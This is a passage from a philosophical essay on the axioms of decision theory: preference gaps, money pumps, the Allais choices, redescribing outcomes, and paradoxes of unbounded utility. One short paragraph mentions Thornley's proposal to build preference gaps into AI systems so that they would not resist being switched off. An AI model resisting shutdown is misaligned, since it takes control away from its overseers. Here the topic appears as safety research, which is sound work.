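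Suppose they have mushroom. John vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they had anchovy, David would veto a change to pepperoni. Unless someone offers them pepperoni or sausage directly, they keep mushroom. So they sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. This gives the pair a complete order: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract could leave one of them worse off. They can correct this by having each concession apply with a probability chosen so that they expect to get anchovy exactly as often as before. Then the only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both of them prefer.

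The contract improves things for John and David, but mainly because their veto is a bad way of choosing. They also plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell list this mismatch among the problems with their own argument. A single agent with the same gaps could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because neither trade goes against its preferences, and then refuse to go back to mushroom. It would get the pepperoni without a contract and without filling any gap. Petersen's results support this reply, since an agent that avoids every sure loss and takes every sure gain cannot improve in this way.

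This dispute had a practical motive, because Thornley had proposed gaps as a way to design AI systems that would not resist being switched off. An agent with a gap between stopping now and running for longer would have no preference for either, even if one became slightly more attractive. The design would fail if agents reliably removed their gaps.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues more generally that inconsistency creates pressure towards consistency. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other couple wants to go out, but one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car is more likely to drive off eventually, because its couple has a reason to resolve their conflict. Likewise, an agent whose preferences conflict has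 a reason to change them if the conflict wastes something it cares about. Its makers may also want to correct it, and more consistent rivals may outcompete it.

Grace doesn't claim that this pressure is always enough to make a creature consistent. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, and she doubts in a footnote whether a truly inconsistent creature must want to reform by its own standards. Her argument also applies less to gaps than to circles. If the would-be lawyer follows Thornley's rule, she doesn't give money away, so she has no waste to eliminate. If she agonises for ten years and takes up neither career, her gap leaves her worse off, and she would be wise to toss a coin, which she can do without coming to prefer the career that comes up.

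The pressure also doesn't determine where an agent will end up. In another of Grace's examples, a creature has no settled view about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Grace expects it to end up valuing a red ball at about twelve blue balls, but eleven or fourteen would also be consistent. Similarly, the would-be lawyer can rank poetry above both versions of the law job, below both, or between them. Each order satisfies transitivity and keeps her preference for the bonus.

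### Gambling with gaps

Recent work has turned from trades to gambles, where gaps cause a different problem. Francis and Gustafsson consider a fair coin that decides the would-be lawyer's career. Under the plain gamble, she gets law on heads and poetry on tails. Under the sweetened gamble, she gets poetry on heads and law on tails, with an extra dollar either way. However the coin lands, she will not prefer the sweetened result to the plain one, because an extra dollar doesn't give her a preference between the two careers. Some philosophers conclude that she may rationally have no preference between the gambles.

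Francis and Gustafsson disagree. They introduce a third gamble, with poetry on heads, law on tails and no extra dollar. The sweetened gamble beats it by a dollar however the coin lands. The third gamble differs from the plain one only in which side of a fair coin brings which career, and that shouldn't matter, so she must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one. The claim that swapping the sides makes no difference even when she can't compare the careers is disputed. They derive it from the less controversial claim that swapping makes no difference when one prize is at least as good as the other in every way, together with transitivity and a principle closely related to independence.

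They also show that one natural way of choosing between gambles brings back the circles. Suppose she always prefers a gamble that gives her something better in at least one case and never gives her anything worse. Now consider three gambles with three equally likely cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Law with bonus | Poetry | Law |
| Second gamble | Law | Law with bonus | Poetry |
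| Third gamble | Poetry | Law | Law with bonus |

She prefers the first gamble's result to the second's in case 1 and has no preference between their results in the other two cases, so she prefers the first gamble to the second. In the same way, she prefers the second to the third and the third to the first, even though all three give her the same chances of the same results. Someone with gaps in her preferences can avoid this circle by considering only the chances of each result, and she has to avoid it because the other consistency requirements still apply to her.

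Francis and Gustafsson think it "far from clear" that gaps are rationally permissible. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, start from the observation that gaps are everywhere in ordinary life, and would rather revise decision theory than have it offer no advice to people with gaps. That gaps are common doesn't prove they are rational, since many mistakes are common too. But the case against gaps is considerably weaker than the case against circles. It requires a principle about ignoring the past that has no other obvious benefit for the person with the gap, and she can avoid the loss without that principle.

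### Goods without a ranking

If gaps are permissible, a rational person's preferences may leave two goods unranked even for her own purposes, which is different from ranking them equally. If she ranked careers in law and poetry equally, an extra dollar for either would be enough to decide between them, and anyone who knew how she valued law would know how she valued poetry. With a gap, there may be no fact about which career is better by her own standards, however carefully she reflects.

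Raz's test applies to value as well as preference. Perhaps neither career is better, and a slightly higher salary would not make the legal career better than the poet's. The gap in her preferences would then accurately reflect the value of the two careers. But the gap could also come from inexperience or from a failure to notice something important, and its consistency with her other preferences wouldn't show which explanation is right. Anyone who claims that one career is better for her has to give a reason that concerns money, fulfilment or the life she would lead.

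## The Allais choices and the redescription of outcomes

A person's preferences can be complete and contain no cycles but still violate independence, the axiom about mixing two gambles with a third. The best-known example is how people usually respond to a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

### Two choices between lotteries

In the first choice, you can have either

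- $1 million for certain, or
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second, you can have either

- an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing, or
- a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In the first, even a 1% risk of leaving with nothing seems too much when they could be certain of a fortune. In the second, an 11% chance of winning feels about the same as a 10% chance, so they try for the bigger prize.

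No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If you prefer the sure million, then

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides gives

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

If you prefer the chance of $5 million in the second choice, then

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0),

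and subtracting 0.89·u(0) gives

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

This contradicts the result from the first choice. The contradiction arises whatever the three utilities are, even if the first million matters more to you than the next four.

Imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each gamble:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
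| Mixed gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same result whichever option you take. If you cover the last column, the two choices look identical. Savage admitted he made the usual choices at first. After laying them out in a table like this one, he decided his second choice had been a mistake. Changing his first choice instead would have been just as consistent.

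Lara Buchak defends the usual choices in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks a rational person may care about how a gamble's good and bad results are spread, as well as their average. To value a gamble in her theory, you start with the utility of the worst result and add each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square that chance. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2. The mixed gamble is then worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, slightly less than the sure million. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, and the chance of $1 million only 0.11² = 0.0121. So both of the usual choices are rational in Buchak's theory, which does not require independence.

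### Counting the disappointment

There is also a way to accept the usual choices and keep independence. Someone who takes the mixed gamble and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after giving up a sure million, and she may regret it for years. Someone who gets nothing in the second choice was probably going to get nothing anyway. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. Write u(r) for the utility of nothing after giving up a sure million. The first choice now tells us that

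0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(r),

while the result from the second choice still contains u(0). Both can be true if u(r) is far enough below u(0), so the contradiction disappears. This is an example of redescription, which means dividing outcomes more finely so that preferences that seemed inconsistent become consistent.

The regret has to be severe. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, u(r) must be below −9, so the regret has to be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, u(r) only has to be below −1. Someone who would get over the loss in a week probably can't honestly defend her choices this way, but the axioms allow her to claim that she would mind that much.

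Redescription also causes a technical problem, which Wedgwood raises in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* against anyone who distinguishes options by what else is on offer. The proof that consistent preferences have a utility function assumes that any outcome can be a prize in any gamble. We found the traveller's utility for Bangkok by comparing Bangkok with gambles between Amsterdam and Cardiff. To measure u(r) in the same way, we would need to offer "nothing, after giving up a sure million" to people who have no sure million to give up. If those gambles are impossible, we can't use the proof.

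This may be less damaging than it sounds. Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that Savage's theory already includes options that people could rarely choose in practice, such as an act that has the same outcome whatever happens. So anyone who accepts Savage's theorem is already willing to ask people about some choices they will never face.

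### Maurice stays at home

Redescription can also remove a circle. Broome's example is a man who shares Allais's first name. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. (Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, since it makes him look cultured.)

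His preferences seem to run in a circle, but he can explain that staying at home is a different outcome when it means refusing to climb. He has four outcomes in mind, which he ranks, from best to worst, as follows:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down the mountains

The economist Amartya Sen gives a similar example, in which a guest chooses between two desserts and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Taking the bigger of two apples is rude in a way that taking a big apple over an orange is not, so it would be strange to call her irrational.

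A trader might still pump money out of Maurice. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and pays again to stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountains. Now staying at home would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he first booked. Broome thinks this is unfair, and compares it to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović disagrees, because the trader doesn't know anything that Maurice doesn't. He argues that if money pumps have any practical importance, consistent preferences ought to protect people from trades like these.

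Broome's reply is better. The trader's last offer turns a pleasant evening at home into a shameful one, so Maurice is paying to escape a harm the trader has just done him. In the same way, a neighbour who plays the trumpet every night until you pay him to stop can keep taking your money, however consistent your preferences are. But Filipović is right that this limits what we can prove with money pumps. We can't say that Maurice paid to end up where he began until we decide whether his evening at home was the same outcome throughout.

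### Broome's argument

Maurice has a sensible excuse, but people with much stranger preferences can use the same one. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we count "Fiat, when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat, when the alternative is Volkswagen" as two outcomes, his preferences no longer form a circle. We can remove any circle of preferences in this way, by splitting one of the options in two according to what the person turned down.

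Broome uses this to argue that moderate Humeans, who criticise combinations of preferences but never a single preference, cannot keep their position. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline, it goes like this:

1. If any difference between outcomes may count, redescription can make any preferences consistent, and the consistency requirements forbid nothing.
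2. So if they are to forbid anything, some differences must be irrelevant.
3. To rule that a difference is irrelevant is to require people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in that way. This is a substantive requirement, because it concerns what the preferences are about.
4. A moderate Humean thinks that any single preference is rationally permissible, so she cannot accept such a requirement.
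5. She must therefore either agree that consistency forbids nothing, which makes her an extreme Humean, or stop being a Humean.

Broome restricts his conclusion to preferences between options that someone could actually have to choose between, which he calls practical preferences. This restriction matters for one of the replies.

His own solution is to accept a substantive requirement that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If refusing to climb really is cowardly, that makes Maurice's evening at home worse, so he may count it as a separate outcome, but Herb has no such justification.

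Filipović shows how hard this rule is to apply. Suppose Maurice doesn't care about cowardice, but would feel silly spending his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes it rational for him to prefer climbing, we need to explain why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen doesn't count too. We seem to have to decide whether a preference is reasonable before we can apply the rule, although the rule was supposed to help us decide. This is a serious difficulty for Broome's solution, but it doesn't undermine his argument against moderate Humeans, which requires only that some differences be irrelevant, not that we can list them.

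Even if Broome is right, requirements of indifference do little to rank preference systems. Reversing every preference in a system leaves its indifferences unchanged, so these requirements, like the four axioms, do not distinguish a system from its reverse. Maurice hates being a coward, but another man might enjoy it. If the difference between a cowardly evening and an ordinary one is relevant, the rule allows either preference. To criticise the man who enjoys cowardice, we would need a further requirement about which outcome is better.

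### Asking people what they care about

James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that consistency can still rule out some preferences if we ask people about choices they could never face. Maurice ranks home above Rome when no mountains are on offer, and Rome above mountaineering. By transitivity, he must prefer an evening at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home would be cowardly whenever he could go mountaineering. But he can imagine it and say which he would prefer. If he prefers the evening at home, his preferences are consistent. Dreier considers him irrational if he never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or doesn't care what he turned down.

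Some people do fail this test, including the candidate with three job offers. She preferred the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it paid more, and it pays more whatever else she turned down. There is therefore no fourth outcome that would remove the cycle in her preferences.

Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong answer in other cases. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She would rather ski than stay at home in any circumstances, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, even though her reasons are no worse than his.

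This only shows that we should split a different outcome for her. Rome is the outcome that changes with the alternatives, so we should ask whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to an evening at home. Presumably she does. Mamou considers a similar repair but objects that people would have to examine a great many imaginary choices before they could claim to be rational. This objection is about how hard the test is to apply when someone has many options, and most consistency requirements are hard to check in full.

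Herb is a bigger problem because, as Filipović points out, he could easily have the imaginary preferences he needs. He likes Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault, so in that situation he may well prefer them to Volkswagen shares. He would then pass the test, although his choices would still be circular.

Philip Pettit had suggested something similar in 1991. He argued that people's motives come from the properties of their options. For example, a man who goes to the cinema instead of visiting his mother may want to go because he will see a film and not want to go because he will disappoint her. Decision theory starts with a list of outcomes, and Pettit thinks we need everyday psychology to work out which properties distinguish them. Mamou finds this appeal to everyday psychology unconvincing and notes that Pettit never discusses whether it would save the moderate Humean's position.

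It might well save her, because it lets her deny Broome's third step. If Maurice didn't care about cowardice, there would be no reason to count his evenings at home as different outcomes. But the difference would be irrelevant because of his own attitudes, not because rationality requires everyone to ignore it. Dreier's test can work the same way, and neither version contains a substantive requirement.

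The drawback is that consistency forbids much less. Filipović observes that people would use the same interests both to decide which outcomes are different and to rank them, so the two could rarely conflict. A moderate Humean also requires preferences about means to fit preferences about ends, so she can still criticise Herb as Filipović describes him. Herb's only aim is a higher return, and the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which shares he turned down. But if Herb admitted that he also cared, for its own sake, which company he turned down, she would have no objection left. Whether this result is acceptable depends on how sure we are that such a person must be irrational.

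### Leaving the description to another theory

Mamou's own reply is that Broome expects decision theory to settle whether a decision has been described correctly, which has to be settled outside the theory. Anyone who describes a decision assumes that the description includes everything the person cares about. If a textbook problem offers you a choice between bets on the colour of a ball, for example, the assumption is that you care about the money and not about how pretty the colours are. Decision theory can then be used only to work out what consistency requires, given that description.

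On this view, Maurice can't use whichever description suits him. Either the list of three outcomes includes everything he cares about and he is inconsistent, or the list of four does and he is consistent. The moderate Humean's claim is about preferences over outcomes that have already been described. Mamou concludes that the moderate Humean neither accepts nor rejects limits on redescription, and that Broome's fourth step is therefore false.

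Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people's choices can depend on how the outcomes are described. They asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. These choices look inconsistent because saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. Mamou replies that this assumes people care only about the number of deaths. If being saved and not dying are different things to them, their choices might be consistent.

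Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory gives Maurice a consistent order even if we describe his options only as Rome, mountaineering and staying at home, but it doesn't help us judge his choices. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of an option is the average of the values of the more specific ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice assigns 3 to an ordinary evening at home, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering and 0 to a cowardly evening at home. If both kinds of evening are equally likely, staying at home is worth 1.5, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. But when someone offers him Rome or home, he knows which kind of evening he would have, and he chooses on that basis. We still have to decide whether he may treat the two evenings differently.

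Mamou is right that the formal theory cannot choose a description, but this leaves Broome's question unanswered. A moderate Humean wants to say that some real people have irrational combinations of preferences, and to say that she first needs a description of their options. Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to describe decisions, and accepts that the general argument against Humeans might succeed there. Filipović argues that this separate theory faces a dilemma. If it includes every difference that people care about, Herb's preferences count as consistent. If it excludes some of them, it relies on a judgement about what people may care about, which Broome said a Humean could not make.

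Filipović prefers to identify outcomes with things that people can have regardless of the alternatives, instead of redescribing them by what people turned down. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 can still be different outcomes, because the money's history doesn't depend on what else was available. But an evening at home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down for it. His preferences then form a cycle, and Filipović thinks this can be rational because transitivity applies in some situations and not in others. If all three options are good enough for Maurice, he can take the first one that comes up, and nobody can drain his money by offering him swaps.

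This keeps transitivity a clear requirement, since nobody can escape it by inventing new outcomes, but someone has to decide where it applies. Filipović suggests judging methods of choice by how well they perform in a given environment, for example by their accuracy and efficiency. He describes his proposal as a brief draft and does not specify what counts as performing well for Maurice, who wants both a pleasant evening and a clear conscience.

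### Preferences as judgements of value

Wedgwood argues, more radically, that the axioms are plausible only if preferences are judgements about what is good. He is arguing against the neo-Humean view that rational choices maximise expected utility, where utility measures how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. He considers three things a preference could be.

A preference could be a matter of liking one thing more than another. But people often have mixed feelings. You might like someone's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. Such feelings aren't irrational, and they don't put your options in a single order.

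A preference could instead be a kind of choice. Wedgwood objects that what we choose can depend on what else is on offer. His example involves careers in the army and the church, but the would-be lawyer's case works the same way. If her only options are poetry and the plain law job, she finds both acceptable. If she can also take the law job with a bonus, she still finds poetry acceptable but not the plain law job. Judging by her choices, she now ranks poetry above the plain law job, which she didn't before. A defender of the axioms could reply that only choices between two options reveal preferences. This answers the would-be lawyer's case but not Maurice's, since he only ever chooses between two options.

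The remaining possibility is that preferring one option means believing that it is better. But suppose you think A is probably slightly better than B, with a smaller chance that B is enormously better than A. You should then choose B, although you believe that A is better. Preferences should therefore depend on each option's expected goodness, which is like expected utility but with goodness in place of utility. Such preferences automatically satisfy transitivity and independence, because they follow the averages of a single set of numbers. But Wedgwood points out that preferences and utility are then redundant, because the person's beliefs about goodness already determine what she should choose.

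The argument assumes that there is no further kind of preference for the axioms to govern. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has proposed one, a comparison of two options that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Wedgwood replies that he can't see how this differs from a judgement of value. Broome (2023), in *John Broome*, an annotated list of his own publications, gives Wedgwood some support. Broome thinks of a preference as a sort of comparative desire, but says it is hard to tell reasoning with preferences from reasoning with beliefs about what is better. But two things can be hard to distinguish without being the same, and a Humean can insist that a person may want something more without thinking it better.

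José Luis Bermúdez raises another difficulty in *Decision Theory and Rationality*. He argues that if decision theory is about which outcomes are really better, it cannot guide anyone's actions, because people can't reason directly from the facts about what is better. Wedgwood's view largely avoids this objection, since he holds that people should follow their expectations of goodness, which they can have without knowing which option is in fact better.

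Caution, which also motivated Buchak's defence of the Allais choices, is a harder problem for Wedgwood. Suppose you can have 100 units of something good for certain, or an even chance of 0 or 201 units. The gamble averages 100.5 units, but Wedgwood accepts that taking the 100 seems rational for any good we can understand without already having a theory of rational choice. He concludes that rational people maximise the expectation of a special kind of goodness, which he calls choiceworthiness. He leaves most of the explanation of choiceworthiness for later work, but says that an option's choiceworthiness can depend on what other options are available.

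This last point makes his view much less strict than it first appears. If choiceworthiness depends on the alternatives, staying at home could be more choiceworthy than Rome on one occasion and less choiceworthy than mountaineering on another, so Maurice's circle would not need redescribing. Someone who makes the usual Allais choices could likewise say that ending up with nothing is less choiceworthy when a sure million was available. Whether either of them is right depends on what makes an option choiceworthy, which we cannot learn from the axioms.

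## Values without an upper limit

Few people would mind if consistency ruled out Herb's preferences. It would matter more if consistency ruled out a view that people hold for moral reasons, and total utilitarianism may be such a view. A total utilitarian judges a possible world by the sum of the well-being in it. In the simplest version, each additional happy life adds the same amount, however many happy people there already are. If she uses that total as her utility function, her utility is unbounded, meaning that for any number, some possible world has a higher utility.

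The four axioms allow values without an upper limit. They usually cover only gambles with finitely many possible results, and such a gamble has a finite expected utility even if there is no limit to how good a result could be. Problems arise with gambles that have infinitely many possible results.

### The St Petersburg gamble

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, 2ⁿ happy people will come into existence who otherwise would not have. The utilitarian's expected utility is

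(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. But the chance that the coin never lands heads is zero, so the number of people will be finite. The utilitarian therefore prefers this gamble, the St Petersburg gamble, to every result it could have. If it brings her sixteen happy people, she would rather have a fresh gamble, and would pay to swap. She would do the same if it brought her a billion.

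Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, reach the same conclusion without using an infinite sum, which is an odd thing to base a choice on. Their character Lin values every dollar equally, as the utilitarian values every happy life. Suppose the gamble pays 2ⁿ dollars if heads first comes up on toss n, but stops after ten tosses and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up. This shortened gamble is worth exactly $10 to Lin. The full gamble never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than $10. The same reasoning works for any number of tosses, so the full gamble is worth more to her than any finite sum of money, even though it can only pay a finite sum.

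The gamble isn't worth an infinite amount either. If Lin had something better than any sum of money, such as true love, she would be certain to lose by trading it for the gamble. So any price she pays for a ticket is either too high or too low.

### McGee's bets

*An Airtight Dutch Book* (McGee 1999) argues that someone with unbounded utility will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) works through the argument with a bettor who values every dollar equally. *Trust in Bayes* (Yudkowsky) restates it for utility that is unbounded in something like human lives.

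A bookmaker will toss a coin until it lands tails, and he offers an endless series of bets on when that will happen:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +$3 | −$4 | | | | −$1 |
| Toss 2 | | +$9 | −$10 | | | −$1 |
| Toss 3 | | | +$21 | −$22 | | −$1 |
| Toss 4 | | | | +$45 | −$46 | −$1 |

Each bet is favourable. Bet 3, for example, has a 1/4 chance of losing $10 and a 1/8 chance of winning $21, so the bettor's expected gain is 12.5 cents. The expected gains from all the bets add up to $2. Yet if he accepts them all, he loses $1 no matter when tails comes up, and Bet 1 costs him $1 if it never does. The stakes roughly double from one bet to the next, so the series works only against someone whose utility has no limit.

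Arntzenius and his colleagues reply that bets that are each worth accepting may not be worth accepting together. They imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she will lose her place in the Garden if she takes infinitely many. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever she does with the others. Yet she shouldn't take them all. Likewise, the bettor can accept any finite number of bets and stop. With the first four he has a 7/8 chance of losing $1 and a 1/16 chance of winning $45, which is a good gamble. There is no best place to stop, since one more bet is always slightly better. If the offers come one at a time and he can't commit himself to stopping, he may lose, but they attribute that to his inability to bind himself, not irrationality.

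This is a good answer to McGee. Eve has only one apple, which limits how much she can enjoy, but accepting every offer still leaves her worse off. So a limit on utility would not protect people from every endless series of attractive offers.

### One swap is enough

Russell and Isaacs give an example that doesn't need an endless series. Lin has a ticket, A, for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger has a ticket, B, for another such gamble with a different coin. He is coming to tell her what A has paid and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She can pay him $50 to stay away.

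Lin reasons backwards. Whatever sum A pays out, B will then be worth more to her than that sum plus $100, so she would accept the swap. But for now A and B offer the same chances of the same sums, so ending up with B and $100 less looks worse than keeping A and paying $50. She therefore pays the $50, although she could have kept both A and her money by meeting him and refusing to swap.

She has also paid to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose a friend with the same preferences had seen A's result and could only advise her whether to swap. She knows that he would tell her to swap whatever the result, and that she doesn't want to follow his advice.

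Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's problem to a rule they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The rule applies when the possibilities are divided into separate cases, each with some chance of being true. There can be infinitely many cases, as long as you can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If you would find B at least as good as A in every case, and better in at least one, you should prefer B to A. Savage's theory contains a finite version of the rule, which is closely related to independence. Lin violates the infinite version. If she learned what A paid, she would prefer B, whatever the amount. If she learned what B paid, she would likewise prefer A. The rule therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other.

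Lin can't use Eve's excuse that no option was best. She had only a few options, and no other was sure to beat meeting the stranger and refusing his offer. Lin could complain that she can't bind her future self, but so could anyone who violates independence for finite gambles. So people who accept finite independence because violating it makes them exploitable have the same reason to accept the infinite version. Someone who rejects even the finite version, as Buchak does, can reject both.

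The rule doesn't quite require a limit on utility. If preferences are complete and transitive and depend only on the chances of each outcome, the rule is equivalent to ordinary independence plus a ban on any endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some fixed baseline. The utilitarian's 2, 4, 8 and 16 lives begin such a series. But Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She chooses whichever gamble gives her the better chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences violate continuity and can't be represented on a single numerical scale, yet they satisfy the rule.

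### A gamble that is better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from even fewer assumptions. Take a gamble whose prizes more than double each time, and exchange each prize for a coin toss between nothing and the next prize:

| Happy lives | Chance | Exchange for an even chance of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 3 |
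| 3 | 1/8 | 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 or 27 |

The utilitarian welcomes every exchange. For instance, she values an even chance of three lives at 1.5 lives, which is better than one for certain. But the exchanges leave all the chances as they were. The chance of getting nothing is still 1/2, because half the chance of every outcome now goes to nothing. The chance of one life is half of the original 1/2 chance of nothing, or 1/4, the chance of three lives is half of 1/4, and so on. By her values, she has improved every part of the gamble, yet she has ended up with the same gamble, so she must rank it as better than itself.

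The proof assumes that no two gambles are each better than the other, that there is an endless series of outcomes each more than twice as good as the last, and that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, even when the gamble has infinitely many parts. It doesn't assume completeness, transitivity or a utility function, so the utilitarian can't avoid the conclusion by leaving some options unranked.

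The problem gets worse if the results can include miserable lives. Suppose a gamble gives one happy life, three miserable ones, nine happy ones, 27 miserable ones and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Count a happy life as 1 and a miserable life as −1. If we pair the results in order, the first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, the second contributes 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative, so the gamble looks worse than nothing. But if we leave the first result by itself, it contributes 1/2. The three miserable lives and the nine happy ones then form a pair that contributes −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, and every later pair is also positive, so the gamble looks better than nothing. This proof requires only the weaker assumption that a gamble made up entirely of gambles better than nothing is itself better than nothing, and likewise for worse.

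### Refusing the infinite gambles

All these arguments extend a rule about finite gambles to infinite ones, so the utilitarian could keep her values and reject the extension. That wouldn't be unreasonable, since rules about finite collections often fail for infinite ones. For example, every finite list of numbers has a largest member, but the list of all whole numbers doesn't.

She could also restrict which gambles she considers. Several commenters on Christiano's essay suggested allowing unbounded utility as long as extremely good outcomes are unlikely enough to keep expected utility finite. *Utility need not be bounded* describes a revision of Savage's axioms that allows both unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite gambles.

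Christiano doubts that this is realistic, because his own uncertainty about how many happy people there are already resembles the St Petersburg gamble. For the expected number to be finite, the chance of a world with 2ⁿ happy people must, roughly, shrink faster than 1/2ⁿ as n grows, and it is hard to see what evidence about the universe would guarantee that. Russell and Isaacs add that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. For example, no finite list covers everything you might see when you look out of the window.

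If physics allows only finitely many outcomes, one of them is the best and the paradoxes disappear, but the utilitarian would have to be certain that the number is finite. She could therefore avoid the paradoxes by restricting the gambles, but the consistency of her moral view would then depend on how large she thinks the universe might be.

### The price of a limit

She could instead accept a limit on utility. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the drawback of doing so. Suppose you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², then a thousand with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces your chance of getting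 it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for a number of years with 50,001 digits, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call people timid if they sometimes refuse a tiny reduction in the chance of a prize, however much bigger the prize becomes. They call people reckless if they would give up any sure prize for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Suppose you start with a sure prize and are never timid. You will then accept a series of trades, each slightly lowering your chance of winning in return for a big enough increase in the prize, until your chance is arbitrarily small. If your preferences are transitive, you prefer this final gamble to the sure prize, which makes you reckless. You can therefore avoid both timidity and recklessness only by giving up transitivity.

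Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if they place no upper limit on value and timid if they place one. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless preferences conflict with plausible dominance principles even if we reject expected utility theory.

A limit has strange effects of its own. Suppose a utilitarian uses the function

u = n / (n + 1),

where n is the number of happy people in millions. This rises with every extra person but never reaches 1. She can create a million happy people for certain, or take a 60% chance of creating two million. If nobody else exists, the sure million has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble only 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so she chooses the sure million. But if 100 million happy people already live on a distant planet, the sure million brings utility to about 0.990196 and the gamble to about 0.990214, so she gambles. Nothing she does affects those people, but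 she has to know about them to make the right choice. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of dependence on remote places and times a serious cost of timidity.

They find a lower limit even harder to believe in, because it would mean that if the world already contained enough agony, another million victims would make it almost no worse.

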